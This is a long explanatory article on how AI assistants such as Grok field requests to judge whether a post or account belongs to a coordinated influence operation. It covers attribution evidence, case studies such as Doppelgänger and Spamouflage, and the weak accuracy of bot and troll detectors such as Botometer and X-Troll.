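# How an AI assistant should answer when asked whether content is part of a coordinated influence operation

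## What people mean when they ask whether a post is part of an influence operation

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway a public debate for a strategic goal while hiding who is behind it. Governments, militaries, political parties, public relations firms and mercenaries all run them, according to DiResta in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. DiResta studied such campaigns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of them between 2019 and 2024. People who suspect an operation now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, which answers publicly on the social network X. They paste in a post, a screenshot or an account name and ask who is behind it.

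Take one such request. A user pastes an angry post about military aid to Ukraine, from an account with a flag and a string of digits in its name, and types: "is this a Russian bot?" It looks like a yes-or-no question. It contains at least five:

1. Is the claim in the post false?
2. Does software run the account?
3. Is the account's identity fake?
4. Is the account acting in concert with others?
5. Does a state direct it or pay for it?

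A yes to any one of these leaves the others open, as a few cases make plain.

| Case | False claim | Automated | Fake identity | In concert | State behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sincere person repeats a story that a state broadcaster made up | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| An openly labelled bot posts weather readings | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| A loner posts under an invented name and a stolen photograph | Either | No | Yes | No | No |
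| Volunteers campaign together under their own names | Either | No | No | Yes | No |
| A content farm abroad poses as locals to earn advertising money | Either | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| A firm with government clients poses as citizens and links to real news | Not plainly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Probably |

An assistant can most easily treat someone unfairly when that person sincerely believes what they posted. Suppose a state invented a story, and the person heard it from a cousin and believed it. The assistant may correctly recognise the story as a known propaganda line, but that is far from enough to show that the person is an agent.

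Accurate posts don't rule out an influence operation either. Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, said in 2019 that most of what coordinated campaigns post isn't provably false and would be acceptable if genuine users posted it (*How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*).

The firm with government clients is a real case. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, whose operators posed as Americans and complained that data centres were pushing up household electricity bills. The complaints appeared on X beside links to genuine news stories, and the operators took the material for some of their comic strips from a legitimate regional newspaper. OpenAI judged that they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company serving provincial governments.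 (OpenAI has an obvious interest in the data-centre debate, which is worth remembering when it describes the other side's campaigners.)

Nearly three months later X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. DiResta writes that politicians were already misrepresenting this as 200,000 Chinese accounts manufacturing opposition to data centres. Many Americans dislike data centres for their own reasons. Even if a state was behind all 200 accounts, that wouldn't show whether electricity bills are rising, or whether the next person who complains about them is genuine.

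### Bots, trolls and coordinated inauthentic behaviour

A bot is an account run wholly or mostly by software. Grok's account on X is an openly automated example. A troll account is run by a person under a false identity as part of an operation. In everyday speech, people blur the two terms. They call an account a bot when they find it suspicious or merely obnoxious, and they may call anyone who picks fights online a troll.

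The difference between an automated account and a deceptive one matters because people run many of the accounts in influence operations. If the assistant takes "is this a Russian bot?" literally, it may reply that the writing looks human. That may well be right, but the user will conclude that the account is genuine, even though a troll account run by a person would have received the same reply. The opposite mistake is to treat automation as proof of deception. An enthusiast who schedules posts with software has a partly automated account but isn't deceiving anyone.

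The line between person and software is also no longer clear. The data-centre operators chose the topics and wrote the prompts, and ChatGPT wrote the comments. The operators also asked it for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. Whether that counts as "mostly software" is a judgment call, and probably not a very useful one to make.

A hidden identity is different from a fake one. X's *Authenticity* policy (2025) allows a user to keep pseudonymous accounts alongside a personal one, up to ten accounts in total, if they serve different purposes. It bans manufactured identities when someone uses them to disrupt or deceive. So a cartoon avatar and a missing surname are not, by themselves, evidence that an account breaks X's rules.

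Platforms use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" when they remove accounts that work together while misleading others about who runs them. Definitions differ between companies and change over time. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, as of November 2026, applies the term to "particularly sophisticated" deception by a network in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta has dropped an earlier requirement that the operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate, so on a plain reading a network with no political aim could now qualify.

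TikTok has kept public debate in. In its March 2026 report under the EU's disinformation code, TikTok lists what its investigators look for before they call something a covert influence operation:

- The accounts are coordinating, for example because one entity operates them or they share devices.
- They are misleading TikTok or its users, for example about where they are or who they are.
- They are trying to manipulate public debate in order to affect a community's decisions, beliefs or opinions.

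TikTok and X both allow people to work together "authentically" for a cause, so the volunteers' coordination doesn't break either platform's rules. The content farm differs from an influence operation in its purpose. Pegum (2024), in *How TikTok counters deceptive behaviour*, explains that financially motivated actors commonly use elections to drive engagement. TikTok removes them under its other rules on deception and doesn't class them as covert influence operations unless they meet the tests above.

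In terms of the five questions, these definitions depend on whether accounts misrepresent who runs them and whether they act together. Neither Meta nor TikTok requires the claim to be false, software to run the accounts or a state to be involved. Someone who asks about a "Russian bot" is therefore asking about a state and automation, but a network can lack both and still be an influence operation under TikTok's definition.

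### What "Russian" can mean

The word "Russian" is also ambiguous. It might mean that the operators are in Russia, that a Russian company employs them, that the Russian government directs or pays them, or only that the post's content would please the Russian government.

Google's disclosures distinguish between who runs an operation and who sponsors it. In the last quarter of 2025, Google removed eight YouTube channels that posted pro-Russian material in English. Its *TAG Bulletin* links them to "Nigeria-based actors" and mentions no sponsor. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* reports that it removed 867 channels linked to Russia, and specifically to a Russian consulting firm. Google did not state that a government was behind the firm.

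An operation can also count as foreign in policy without any state involvement. Meta defines foreign interference as coordinated inauthentic behaviour whose operators are in a different country from the audience they target. Meta once had a separate category for operations attributable to a government, but its current policy text doesn't include one.

Many influence operations are domestic. The Boston Globe (2024) reported that most of the covert operations TikTok said it dismantled in early 2024 came from the same country as their target audience. A user who asks whether a post is part of a Russian operation and gets a well-founded "no" may still be looking at a domestic one.

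Attribution is a judgment about who runs or sponsors an account, network or campaign, and it takes more evidence than showing that an account is fake. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes one cluster of accounts whose operators wrote in Simplified Chinese and used vocabulary typical of China's public security system. In one case, they called their own accounts a "water army", the common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform in coordination. OpenAI still could not establish which institution the operators belonged to.

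### Where the question comes up

In a private chat, only the user sees the answer unless someone shares a screenshot. The user may be worried, curious, or looking for something to use against an opponent. The assistant can ask which of the five questions the user cares about, and the user can supply more material.

When someone asks in public, the accused person can read the answer. On X, anyone can tag Grok under a stranger's post, and Grok replies in the same thread. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges and found that users made 79.8% of the requests as replies in existing threads. Grok took a median of 2.68 minutes to respond, and the median answer got 44 impressions. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues) found in a later sample that half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer after two days. Such small audiences limit the damage from a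 wrong accusation, but less than the view counts suggest, because the few readers are likely to include the accused and whoever is arguing with them.

People also ask for different reasons in public. Mei and colleagues sorted exchanges by the role that Grok played, and in 19.4% of them it was an advocate, brought in to support the user's side of an argument. Some users quoted Grok's earlier posts against their opponents. Others asked it to reproach someone for hateful or toxic behaviour, which it typically did. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) had a language model code requests to Grok for sincerity, and it classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. The exact figure is somewhat doubtful because it is far higher than the share that earlier studies excluded or coded as humour. But their spot-checks did find users who tagged the bot to mock a poster, so "Is this a Russian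 bot?" under a stranger's post can be meant as an insult.

Moderators, journalists and researchers also ask this question professionally, and they bring data. OpenAI's investigators had the operators' prompts and the work reports they had uploaded. On X, they could compare when accounts were created, how few followers they had, and which of them had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. In October 2022 Twitter, as X was then called, gave outside researchers 705,864 tweets from six networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. Twitter had already removed the accounts and connected three of the networks to China and three to Iran. According to DiResta, the researchers still had to work out how the networks behaved, how well Twitter's attribution held up and whether anyone had paid attention. Most of the tweets drew little attention, and 592,333 had no likes.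 Analysts like these are asking about a network's activity over months, and they can use an answer such as "likely, on these grounds", which someone in the middle of a quarrel usually can't.

### How often people ask

X users made almost 1.4 million fact-checking requests to the AI assistants Grok and Perplexity between March and September 2025, according to an estimate by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand that the news site Indicator reported. Those requests made up an estimated 7.6% of all interactions with the two assistants. The most common message to Grok was some form of "is this true?"

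Requests about who runs an account are much harder to count. *Asking Grok* is one of the largest studies of what people want from an assistant on social media, but it doesn't count these requests separately. Bobek and colleagues collected Grok's replies from 7 March 2025, the date they give for its integration into X, to 28 May, and matched each reply to the post that prompted it. A language model then assigned each prompt a single intent from a list of nine. Information requests made up 36.6%, verification 17.8%, debate 12.5% and humour 9.9%. The rest were content understanding, casual chat, image generation, harassment and "other".

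None of the nine intent categories is for questions about who is behind an account. "Is this account real?" could have been labeled as verification, whose examples include "Is this real?", or as an information request, whose examples include "Who is in this picture?" The labels are also approximate. The model's average balanced accuracy on intent was 0.767 when compared with two research assistants who coded 500 of the exchanges by hand.

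Wack and Warren's data don't help here because they collected their 47,899 requests by searching for phrases such as "is this true" and "fact-check this". The sample therefore excludes people who asked only "is this a bot?"

Mei and colleagues provide the closest thing to a count. They examined 41,735 English-language exchanges from August to November 2025 and found that in about 3% of them Grok acted as what they call a "Platform Insider", a source of information about X and its users. In some of these, users pointed Grok to accounts they took for trolls. One user had noticed three accounts using the same unusual words and asked whether they belonged to a botnet, a group of bots under common control. But the category also includes people asking why X had supposedly censored them, which words X bans, and whether someone in a post has other social media accounts, so questions about influence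 operations can only be a fraction of that 3%. Other such questions may be counted under different roles, because the study gave each exchange only one role and an accusation made during an argument could easily count as advocacy.

Even a very small share of posts would amount to a lot of accusations. Posts mentioning Grok averaged 23,194 an hour over those three months, or about 557,000 a day. If, hypothetically, one in a thousand asked whether an account was a bot, a troll or a foreign agent, that would be more than 500 a day on X, not counting private chats.

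## What investigators need before they name a culprit, and what an assistant can see

An investigator who came across the angry post about military aid to Ukraine would treat it as a lead. They would try to find out which other accounts posted the same thing and when, where the post's links go and who registered those websites, who created the account, and who paid for the work. The post itself contains almost none of this information.

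### The three kinds of evidence

Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, sorted the evidence for an attribution into three kinds. Technical evidence is the traces an operation leaves in digital systems, such as a web domain registration. Behavioural evidence is how accounts act, including when they post, whom they amplify and how they disguise themselves. Contextual evidence covers the content, the political setting and who stands to benefit. They added a legal and ethical check on whether blaming someone is proportionate and what consequences it might have.

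Investigators may work from open sources, from proprietary data that a company holds, or from classified intelligence. The table gives examples of each.

| | Open sources | Proprietary sources | Classified sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Owners of web domains, IP addresses, company ties | A platform's records of who created an account and from where | Intercepted signals, platform data obtained by warrant |
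| Behavioural | Posting times, cross-posting, who follows and shares whom | The same for private accounts and closed groups, plus attempts to get round security features | Messages or money passing between suspects |
| Contextual | Storylines, language, political events, likely beneficiaries | Material from earlier takedowns with suspected links | Secret assessments of a state's aims |
| Legal and ethical check | Libel, research ethics, the investigator's own safety | Users' privacy, the company's commercial and political interests | Protection of sources, strategy towards the state concerned |

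Hardly anyone has access to all of this. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 published reports on influence operations and found that only 19 made an attribution of their own. Another 26 cited someone else's, 10 added evidence to someone else's, and 4 made none. Usually the original attribution came from a platform that hadn't released its technical data. Graphika, a company that maps online networks, once wrote that it had too little evidence to verify a platform's attribution to Russian military intelligence. DiResta recalls that outside evidence only sometimes supported a platform's account of a network. So an assistant's statement that a network was Russian often repeats a platform's conclusion at second or third hand.

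In January 2026 the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence and a Ukrainian government centre published *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026), which tests the framework on real cases. Its examples vary a good deal in strength.

The best technical example concerns RT and Sputnik, the Russian state outlets that the EU banned in 2022. Analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, looked for websites that carried their material under new addresses. They compared registration dates, servers and the tracking codes that site owners use to collect visitor statistics. They counted a site only if it matched on at least two technical indicators. Sites with the same tracking code send their statistics to the same account, which unrelated owners have little reason to share.

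The technical evidence is much weaker for the website of a foundation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. The site shared a server with about 1,700 others, listed a "private person" as its owner and got a new free security certificate about every 90 days. Smith and colleagues suggest that the choice of certificate could indicate a preference for anonymity, though they say that none of these signs proves anything alone. That provider's certificates last 90 days, and many harmless sites use them. Prigozhin's known role is much stronger evidence of a link to Russia than the site's server records.

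For behavioural evidence, they traced a false story about Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers attacking each other. At least 17 Kremlin-linked outlets carried it. The Russian news agency Ria Novosti cited the Telegram channel of the propagandist Andrey Marochko, but Tass, another Russian agency, had published the story before Marochko posted it, which is hard to explain if he was the source. Three other outlets published the same text and picture at the same moment. This is weaker evidence, because ordinary syndication can produce it too.

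One example of contextual evidence comes from a video in which a supposed former Cartier intern accused Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, of spending $1.1 million at the jeweller. An Italian news site found that the woman was a student from St Petersburg. The story also fitted an old Russian theme, that Ukraine squanders Western aid.

A single pasted post usually contains only contextual evidence, which on its own is the weakest of the three kinds. Pamment and Smith warn that asking who benefits can mislead, because operators can make a campaign look like someone else's. Real people also say the same things as operators. In 2018 Facebook removed a group that an operation had created to promote a demonstration, and hundreds of real people had signed up for it.

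The legal and ethical check can stop an attribution even when the evidence about content is good. Smith and colleagues give the example of a person living in the EU who spreads pro-Kremlin messages. An analyst may decline to name that person because the law protects their speech, but might name them after finding a direct link to a Russian company. An assistant replying under a stranger's post faces the same decision, usually without evidence of such a link.

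### How far a state is involved

Even when investigators know who ran an operation, they may not know what the government had to do with it. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale that Jason Healey devised in 2012 for cyberattacks, the "spectrum of state responsibility". It has ten stages:

- State-prohibited: the government helps to stop the operation.
- State-prohibited-but-inadequate: the government would like to stop it but lacks the laws or the skills.
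- State-ignored: the government knows about it and, as a matter of policy, does nothing.
- State-encouraged: outsiders run it with the government's encouragement. Officials may be repeating its storylines.
- State-shaped: outsiders run it with some state support. Signs include informal coordination with officials, or storylines that change when the government's do.
- State-coordinated: the state coordinates the outsiders and helps them, often covertly. The evidence might be a procurement contract or technical support.
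- State-ordered: the state directs proxies to act for it, so investigators need evidence of command.
- State-rogue-conducted: officials run it without their government's knowledge or approval.
- State-executed and state-integrated: the government runs it directly, with its own staff and resources.

Anyone with a search engine can find an official repeating a storyline. But most of the evidence for calling an operation "state-coordinated", or anything stronger, consists of contracts, payments and private messages, which outsiders rarely see.

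The exact stage matters for the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg troll farm that Prigozhin allegedly owned. The Russian state did not own the agency, but the agency probably acted on the state's behalf or instructions. Pamment and Smith complain that undefined phrases such as "Kremlin-backed" leave readers unsure how far the government was involved.

Investigators sometimes know who sponsored an operation but not who ran it. US Central Command sponsored a group of foreign-language news sites and acknowledged this on their "About" pages, while covert personas shared links to some of them. The Stanford researchers who studied the network couldn't determine which contractors ran which parts of it, according to Lawfare.

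Smith and colleagues work through one case, a campaign about corruption in Ukraine. Analysts collected more than 130,000 messages from the second half of 2023 and found 86 incidents, each a cluster of at least six messages on a shared theme. In a subset of 50 incidents, several Telegram channels reposted the same material within one to three minutes. In one incident, 11 accounts left 19 identical or nearly identical comments under posts by Ukrainian media, and the wording matched templates from a Telegram channel called Digital Army of Russia. Activity rose after President Zelenskyy's visit to the United States that December. The analysts had no payment records or contracts, and they acknowledged that some people spread the material unwittingly. They concluded with high confidence that the campaign was between state-shaped and state-coordinated.

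The comment templates are strong evidence that someone organised those comments. There is less evidence for the report's strongest conclusion, "state-coordinated". According to the report, much of the evidence for that label is visible only to people with proprietary data, which the analysts largely lacked. The contextual evidence is also partly circular, because the analysts classed incidents as pro-Kremlin when the storylines resembled Kremlin propaganda, then counted that resemblance as evidence of the Kremlin's involvement. An assistant can easily make the same mistake with one post by recognising a "Russian narrative" and treating that as proof of Russian involvement.

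Smith and colleagues' general rule is still sound. A robust attribution needs independent indicators from at least two of the three kinds of evidence, along with a statement of the gaps and the range of confidence.

### What high, moderate and low confidence require

Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) is a simplified version of the same framework. Microsoft's analysts kept the three kinds of evidence, dropped classified sources and took their confidence levels from US intelligence practice:

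- High confidence generally requires high-quality information, or an issue that allows a solid judgment. The judgment can still be wrong.
- Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but isn't good enough or well enough corroborated for more.
- Low confidence means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that the analysts have serious concerns about their sources.

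A verdict on one pasted post would be low confidence at best. A user may mistake "low confidence" for a sign that the suspicion has some basis.

Microsoft attaches no percentages to these levels. Smith and colleagues do, in a table comparing several scales, where "high" under Microsoft's model covers 60% to 79%. But in their own corruption case, "high" means 80% or more, which is "very high" in the same table. The difference matters to the person accused, because at 60%, two accusations in five would be wrong.

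Graphika avoids some of this confusion by using one scale for how good and how well corroborated the sources are, and another for how probable the conclusion is. In *#PuppetMaster*, an April 2026 investigation, Graphika's analysts could therefore write "with high confidence" that a shop was "very likely" a supplier of Facebook accounts.

### Taking the Doppelgänger attribution apart

Doppelgänger is a Russian operation known for cloning the websites of real newspapers. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (October 2026) attributes a new network on X to Doppelgänger with high confidence. The network targeted the US midterms, Israel's election and France's 2027 presidential race. Alethea sells this kind of analysis, so it benefits commercially from a striking discovery, but the report lists its grounds in enough detail to show what each one depends on.

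One account, posing as an Israeli woman, wrote, "I keep a go-bag by the door, ready to flee to the airport." A real Israeli could have written that. Other posts accused President Macron of paying for distant wars while French people struggled, which plenty of French voters believe. If a user pasted any one of these posts into a chat, its text would give the assistant almost no reason to suspect Russia, or an operation at all.

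The link in a post is more useful. Many of the links led through a throwaway domain, a cloaking page and a redirect server to a fake article on a clone of Israel's Walla! News or France's *Le Parisien* or *Le Point*. Anyone who follows such a link to the end can discover from a single post that the news site is a forgery, though the person who posted it may have been fooled too. A screenshot usually leaves out the link, and a cloaking page can send different visitors to different places, so an assistant's browsing tool may end up somewhere harmless.

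The next findings depend on data from many accounts. More than 50 accounts wrote the original posts. All were created on 6 or 7 September, and each posted once, in one of three waves between 7 and 9 October, with bursts timed to the second. More than 1,000 other accounts then spread those posts by quoting them, without added text, in replies to popular posts by politicians, news outlets and sports accounts. The amplifying accounts that Alethea sampled were all created within the same 8.5 hours on 5 October, except for a few older ones with more developed identities.

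Very little of this would show up in a single account. An account that is a few days old, with no picture and four random characters at the end of its name, may belong to someone who has just joined. Each amplifier posted only about once every 14 minutes, although together they produced about 80 posts a minute. An analyst also needs exact creation times for a large sample to see the 8.5-hour window, but an X profile shows only the month the account was created. Evidence also disappears when X suspends accounts. Alethea estimated that the network made 150,000 quote-posts over the three days, but after suspensions only about 38,000 were still visible on the original posts by 10 October.

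Some of the strongest evidence of a single operator comes from domain registration records. Someone registered the imitation *Le Parisien* and *Le Point* domains seven seconds apart on 12 May 2025, and the imitation Walla! domain 90 minutes later. The sites were not used until 17 months later. Reading the posts would not reveal the registration times, but anyone who has found the domains can look up their records.

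The evidence so far points to one operator but doesn't identify it. Alethea names Doppelgänger mainly because the campaign resembles Doppelgänger's earlier activity. Doppelgänger had impersonated the same three news outlets before, reporters and researchers had repeatedly described its chains of redirects, and Alethea had documented its blank quote-posts in 2024. But others can copy a published method, and Alethea acknowledges that commercial vendors sell parts of this one. None of the four grounds Alethea lists is a server or account shared with an earlier wave. Doppelgänger is the most likely explanation because so many details match, but an imitator is still possible.

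Alethea depends on other people's work for evidence of the Russian state's role. The US Department of Justice had already traced Doppelgänger to two Russian companies, Structura and the Social Design Agency, and concluded that Russia's Presidential Administration directed their work. That would make Doppelgänger state-ordered on Healey's scale. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency had analysed leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, which showed that Israel and France were standing targets. An investigator could not learn any of this from the new network's posts alone.

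Most of the amplifiers also carried X location labels pointing to Turkey. An assistant that relied on those labels would have blamed the wrong country. Alethea discounted them because operators can mask their connection points, and because the network's content was hostile to Turkey. The first reason is stronger, because the second is "who benefits" reasoning again, which a clever operator could exploit.

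Many suspicious accounts in one place don't prove a single sponsor, either. DFRLab's *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign* (2026) describes two separate influence operations, one Filipino and one Chinese, that targeted the same Facebook pages in the Philippines. A profile from one operation replied to a profile from the other.

### An account with two pasts

Graphika's *The #Americans - Season 2*, published on 30 October 2026, describes three sets of activity on X ahead of the US midterms, all connected to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation. The largest account had more than 200,000 followers and presented itself as a Philippine culture blog. It was dormant from 2022 to 2024 and now posts pro-China material and divisive content about the United States.

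ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) reports that Graphika could not determine whether someone had hijacked the account or whether its original operator had sold it or otherwise lost control of it. If someone hijacked it, the original owner is a victim, and telling their followers "this person is a Chinese agent" would be cruel. If the owner sold it, they may not have known who the buyer was. X may be able to tell which happened from changes in logins, devices and email addresses. An assistant that reads the old posts will probably conclude that the account is genuine, while one that reads the new posts may conclude that it belongs to an operation, and both could be right about the posts they read.

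In all three sets of activity, some of the punctuation was full-width, the kind a Chinese-language keyboard produces when someone types English on it. This clue can appear in a single post, but it is only evidence of which keyboard someone used, and many people in the United States with no connection to Beijing type in Chinese. Graphika gave it weight because there was much other evidence. Some of the accounts had previously attacked Chinese dissidents and engaged with pro-China accounts, and most of the engagement came from a small circle of accounts within each network.

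Attributing Spamouflage to the Chinese state took years. Graphika uncovered the network in September 2019 and said in an early report that it had not been able to establish a connection with government entities. By 2024 Graphika's chief intelligence officer was calling it an operation "run by Chinese state actors", in remarks to the Associated Press that Graphika (2024) republished. An assistant trained on both statements needs to identify which is newer.

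As with Doppelgänger, location is an unreliable guide to who is behind the operation. In April 2026 Graphika traced some of the Facebook accounts used by Spamouflage, a Chinese operation, to a shop that sold accounts in bulk. It placed the shop in Bangladesh with high confidence, partly because the shop's instructional videos included a Bengali voice and a Facebook account located in Dhaka.

### What is left for the assistant

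An account page shows some facts that the text of a post doesn't, and X's location labels look like the most useful of them. When X launched the labels worldwide in November 2025, they placed some popular pro-Trump accounts outside the United States. Within hours X had removed some of the information about where accounts were created, and its head of product said the data were "not 100%", as Fortune (2025) reported. A surprising label is a reason to ask more questions, because the account's owner may live abroad or may just be using a VPN, a service that hides where a user connects from.

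If the user can supply a thousand timestamped posts from many accounts, the assistant can look for identical wording, bursts of posts within seconds, and accounts that only amplify one another. Ideally, the sample would also include posts from ordinary people discussing the same subject, so that the assistant can see what normal traffic looks like. All of this is behavioural evidence, which can support a finding of coordination but seldom identifies a sponsor.

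With web search, an assistant can check whether an organization with better data, such as Alethea or X, has already named the account, and can report who named it and on what grounds. Finding no such report is only weak evidence that the account is genuine, because most accounts have never been investigated and published reports often name only a few examples.

Search results can also be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. Alethea found that Google had indexed Doppelgänger's fabricated articles, and it warned that chatbots, Grok in particular, might cite them. Reputable outlets make mistakes too. Between 7 and 11 October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex. Viral posts soon claimed that Russian bots had fallen silent among supporters of Donald Trump, Reform UK and the German party AfD. The real *Le Parisien* repeated a version of the claim,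 so an assistant that searched the web that week could have found a national newspaper supporting it. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* explains that the most cited chart measured automated web traffic, mostly from Yandex's own search crawler, and counted no social media accounts. Graphika counted 40,365 posts in AfD-related communities on Sunday 11 October, 4% fewer than the 42,040 a week earlier. That figure had recently swung by as much as 38% from one Sunday to the next.

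The table applies these limits to the five questions inside "is this a Russian bot?"

| What the assistant has | Is the claim false? | Does software run it? | Is the identity fake? | Is it acting in concert? | Is a state behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One post | Sometimes, if the claim is checkable | Rarely | Rarely; a link to a forged site is a warning sign | No | No |
| An account page | Little better than one post | Sometimes, from an open bot label or an inhuman posting rate | Sometimes, from contradictions in the biography or history | No | No; a location label is only a lead |
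| A thousand posts with timestamps, from many accounts | Only for claims it can check | Often, from timing and repetition | Sometimes, from reused biographies or personal stories | Often, if there is normal traffic to compare | Rarely, and not from timing alone |
| Web search | Often | If someone has investigated the account | If someone has investigated it, or the real owner of a photograph turns up | If a published investigation names the account or its network | Only by citing someone else's attribution and its grounds |

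## How accurately detectors and language models identify such accounts

Some detectors use only an account's text, some use its behavior, and some compare it with many other accounts. Their published scores range from little better than guessing to nearly perfect. Much of that range comes from which accounts the researchers chose for the test, so a score means little unless the reader knows which accounts were used.

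### Text alone

In *X-Troll*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can recognise troll accounts from their writing. They used 358 accounts that Twitter had removed, drawn from three campaigns: a Russian one against NATO, one by the Internet Research Agency, and a Chinese one about Xinjiang. They compared these with 1,684 users who had posted on related subjects and 2,000 random users. Each model read an account's posts, decided whether it was a troll account and, if so, named the campaign.

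The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged accounts that truly belong to an operation) and sensitivity (the share of operation accounts that the method flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector that does badly on either measure gets a low score.

| Model | Troll or not, no examples | Troll or not, five examples | Which campaign, no examples | Which campaign, five examples |
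|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.523 | 0.618 | 0.396 | 0.493 |
| Gemma-7B, a small open model, after extra training | 0.585 | 0.680 | 0.440 | 0.535 |
| X-Troll, built on Gemma-7B | 0.648 | 0.717 | 0.547 | 0.616 |

GPT-4's F1 of 0.523 is not enough to work out what share of the trolls it found or what share of the accounts it flagged were genuine. It could have found 52% of the trolls, with genuine accounts making up 48% of those it flagged. It could also have found 95% of the trolls, with genuine accounts making up 64% of those it flagged.

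F1 also depends on the share of test accounts that are trolls. In the full dataset about 9% are, and a rule that labels every account a troll would score 0.16. In an evenly split test, the same rule would score 0.67, well above GPT-4's score.

Whatever the mix, GPT-4's scores are much too low to justify accusing anyone. GPT-4 also had an easier job than an assistant looking at one pasted post. The troll accounts had published more than 300 posts each on average, and the campaign had to be one of a few known ones, whereas a real user's question could involve any government, any company or nobody at all. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and would probably do better, but these figures can't be used to estimate by how much.

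X-Troll outperformed GPT-4 by adding specialist knowledge to a smaller model. Tian and colleagues trained four adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a model whose original weights stay fixed. One was trained to recognize how trolls praise and condemn, one to detect propaganda in a post, one to identify the propaganda technique used, and one to detect trolls. The system weighs the four together and highlights the words that most influenced its decision.

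The system's "no examples" score slightly overstates how well it performs without examples, because experts had annotated 586 posts from these same three campaigns to train the first adapter. In a separate experiment on the contribution of each adapter, the complete system scored 0.885 on detecting trolls and 0.870 on naming the campaign. These scores are higher most likely because the system had many more labelled examples to learn from, which nobody has for an operation that is still undiscovered.

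In one of its errors, X-Troll classified a genuine user as a troll, and the words it highlighted included "human civilization" and other phrases typical of people who discuss geopolitics. The user wrote abstractly about subjects that trolls also write about. An assistant could make the same mistake about whoever wrote the post about military aid to Ukraine.

### One account's profile and behaviour

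For years, researchers used Botometer, a tool from Indiana University, to judge whether a Twitter account was a bot. It calculated more than 1,000 features of the account, including its creation date, how often it tweeted, the pattern of retweets around it and the language it used. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then used those features to score the account from 0 to 1, based on accounts that people had already labelled "bot" or "human". In many studies, any account scoring above 0.5 counted as a bot.

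In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), Gallwitz and Kreil ran Botometer on accounts that certainly belonged to real people or institutions.

| Group | Date of test | Share that Botometer classed as bots |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the US Congress | April 2018 | 47% |
| Members of the US Congress | May 2019 | 0.4% |
| NASA-related accounts | May 2019 | 10.5% |
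| Nobel laureates | May 2019 | 12% |
| Reuters journalists | May 2019 | 17.7% |
| Staff of the German news agency dpa | May 2019 | 35.9% |

Congress did not become a hundred times more human in 13 months. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that someone had added the members' accounts to Botometer's training data as examples of humans. That is a guess, and a general retraining of the tool could also have lowered the figure. But if they are right, the 0.4% shows only that Botometer could classify accounts for which it already had the answers. The error rate on accounts outside the training data is the one that matters to a stranger, and in the same month Botometer was still getting more than a third of dpa's staff wrong. (The other groups' figures all date from May 2019, so they don't show whether Botometer had improved on those groups too.)

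Botometer also misclassified 36% of the known bots on a list from *New Scientist* as human, and 60.7% of those on a list from Botwiki, a site that catalogues bots.

Well-known people are an unusual sample, so Gallwitz and Kreil also examined accounts that Botometer had flagged in ordinary use. They scored the followers of seven German political parties, and Botometer flagged 270,572 as bots, even with a strict threshold of 0.76. They picked 109 at regular intervals down the list, inspected each by hand and found no bots. More than a fifth of these accounts had tweeted only once. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017.

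They then obtained the list of bots from a published study of tweets about vaccines. Of 121 accounts they could inspect, 116 showed no sign of automation, and several belonged to doctors and public health researchers tweeting under their own names. The other five were partly automated and harmless. Precision was therefore about 4% for automation of any kind and zero for malicious bots. The original sample of 132 also included 11 accounts that no longer existed, and one would most expect to find real bots among deleted accounts. Even if all 11 had been bots, nearly nine in ten of the flags would still have been wrong.

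Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) responded in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. Two of the six, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, had helped develop Botometer. The group objects that social media teams typically manage public figures' accounts, which therefore don't represent ordinary users. They also accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of shifting definitions. Botometer's developers count a partly automated account as a bot, whereas Gallwitz and Kreil counted people who cross-posted through apps, and news agencies that posted headlines automatically, as human. Cresci and colleagues also think it unreasonable to condemn a whole field because of one tool.

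The last objection is fair. The point about definitions is also fair, but it explains only some of the results. It might explain a local party branch that cross-posted from Facebook, or the six people in the German sample whose games had tweeted their progress, but not the woman with the Microsoft problem. The complaint about public figures doesn't apply to the two samples of flagged accounts, which came from ordinary use of the tool. Cresci and colleagues themselves write that detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem" and advise researchers always to check some of the results by hand.

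In any case, Botometer looks only for automation, so even a perfect version would miss a troll account run by a person.

#### Actions instead of words

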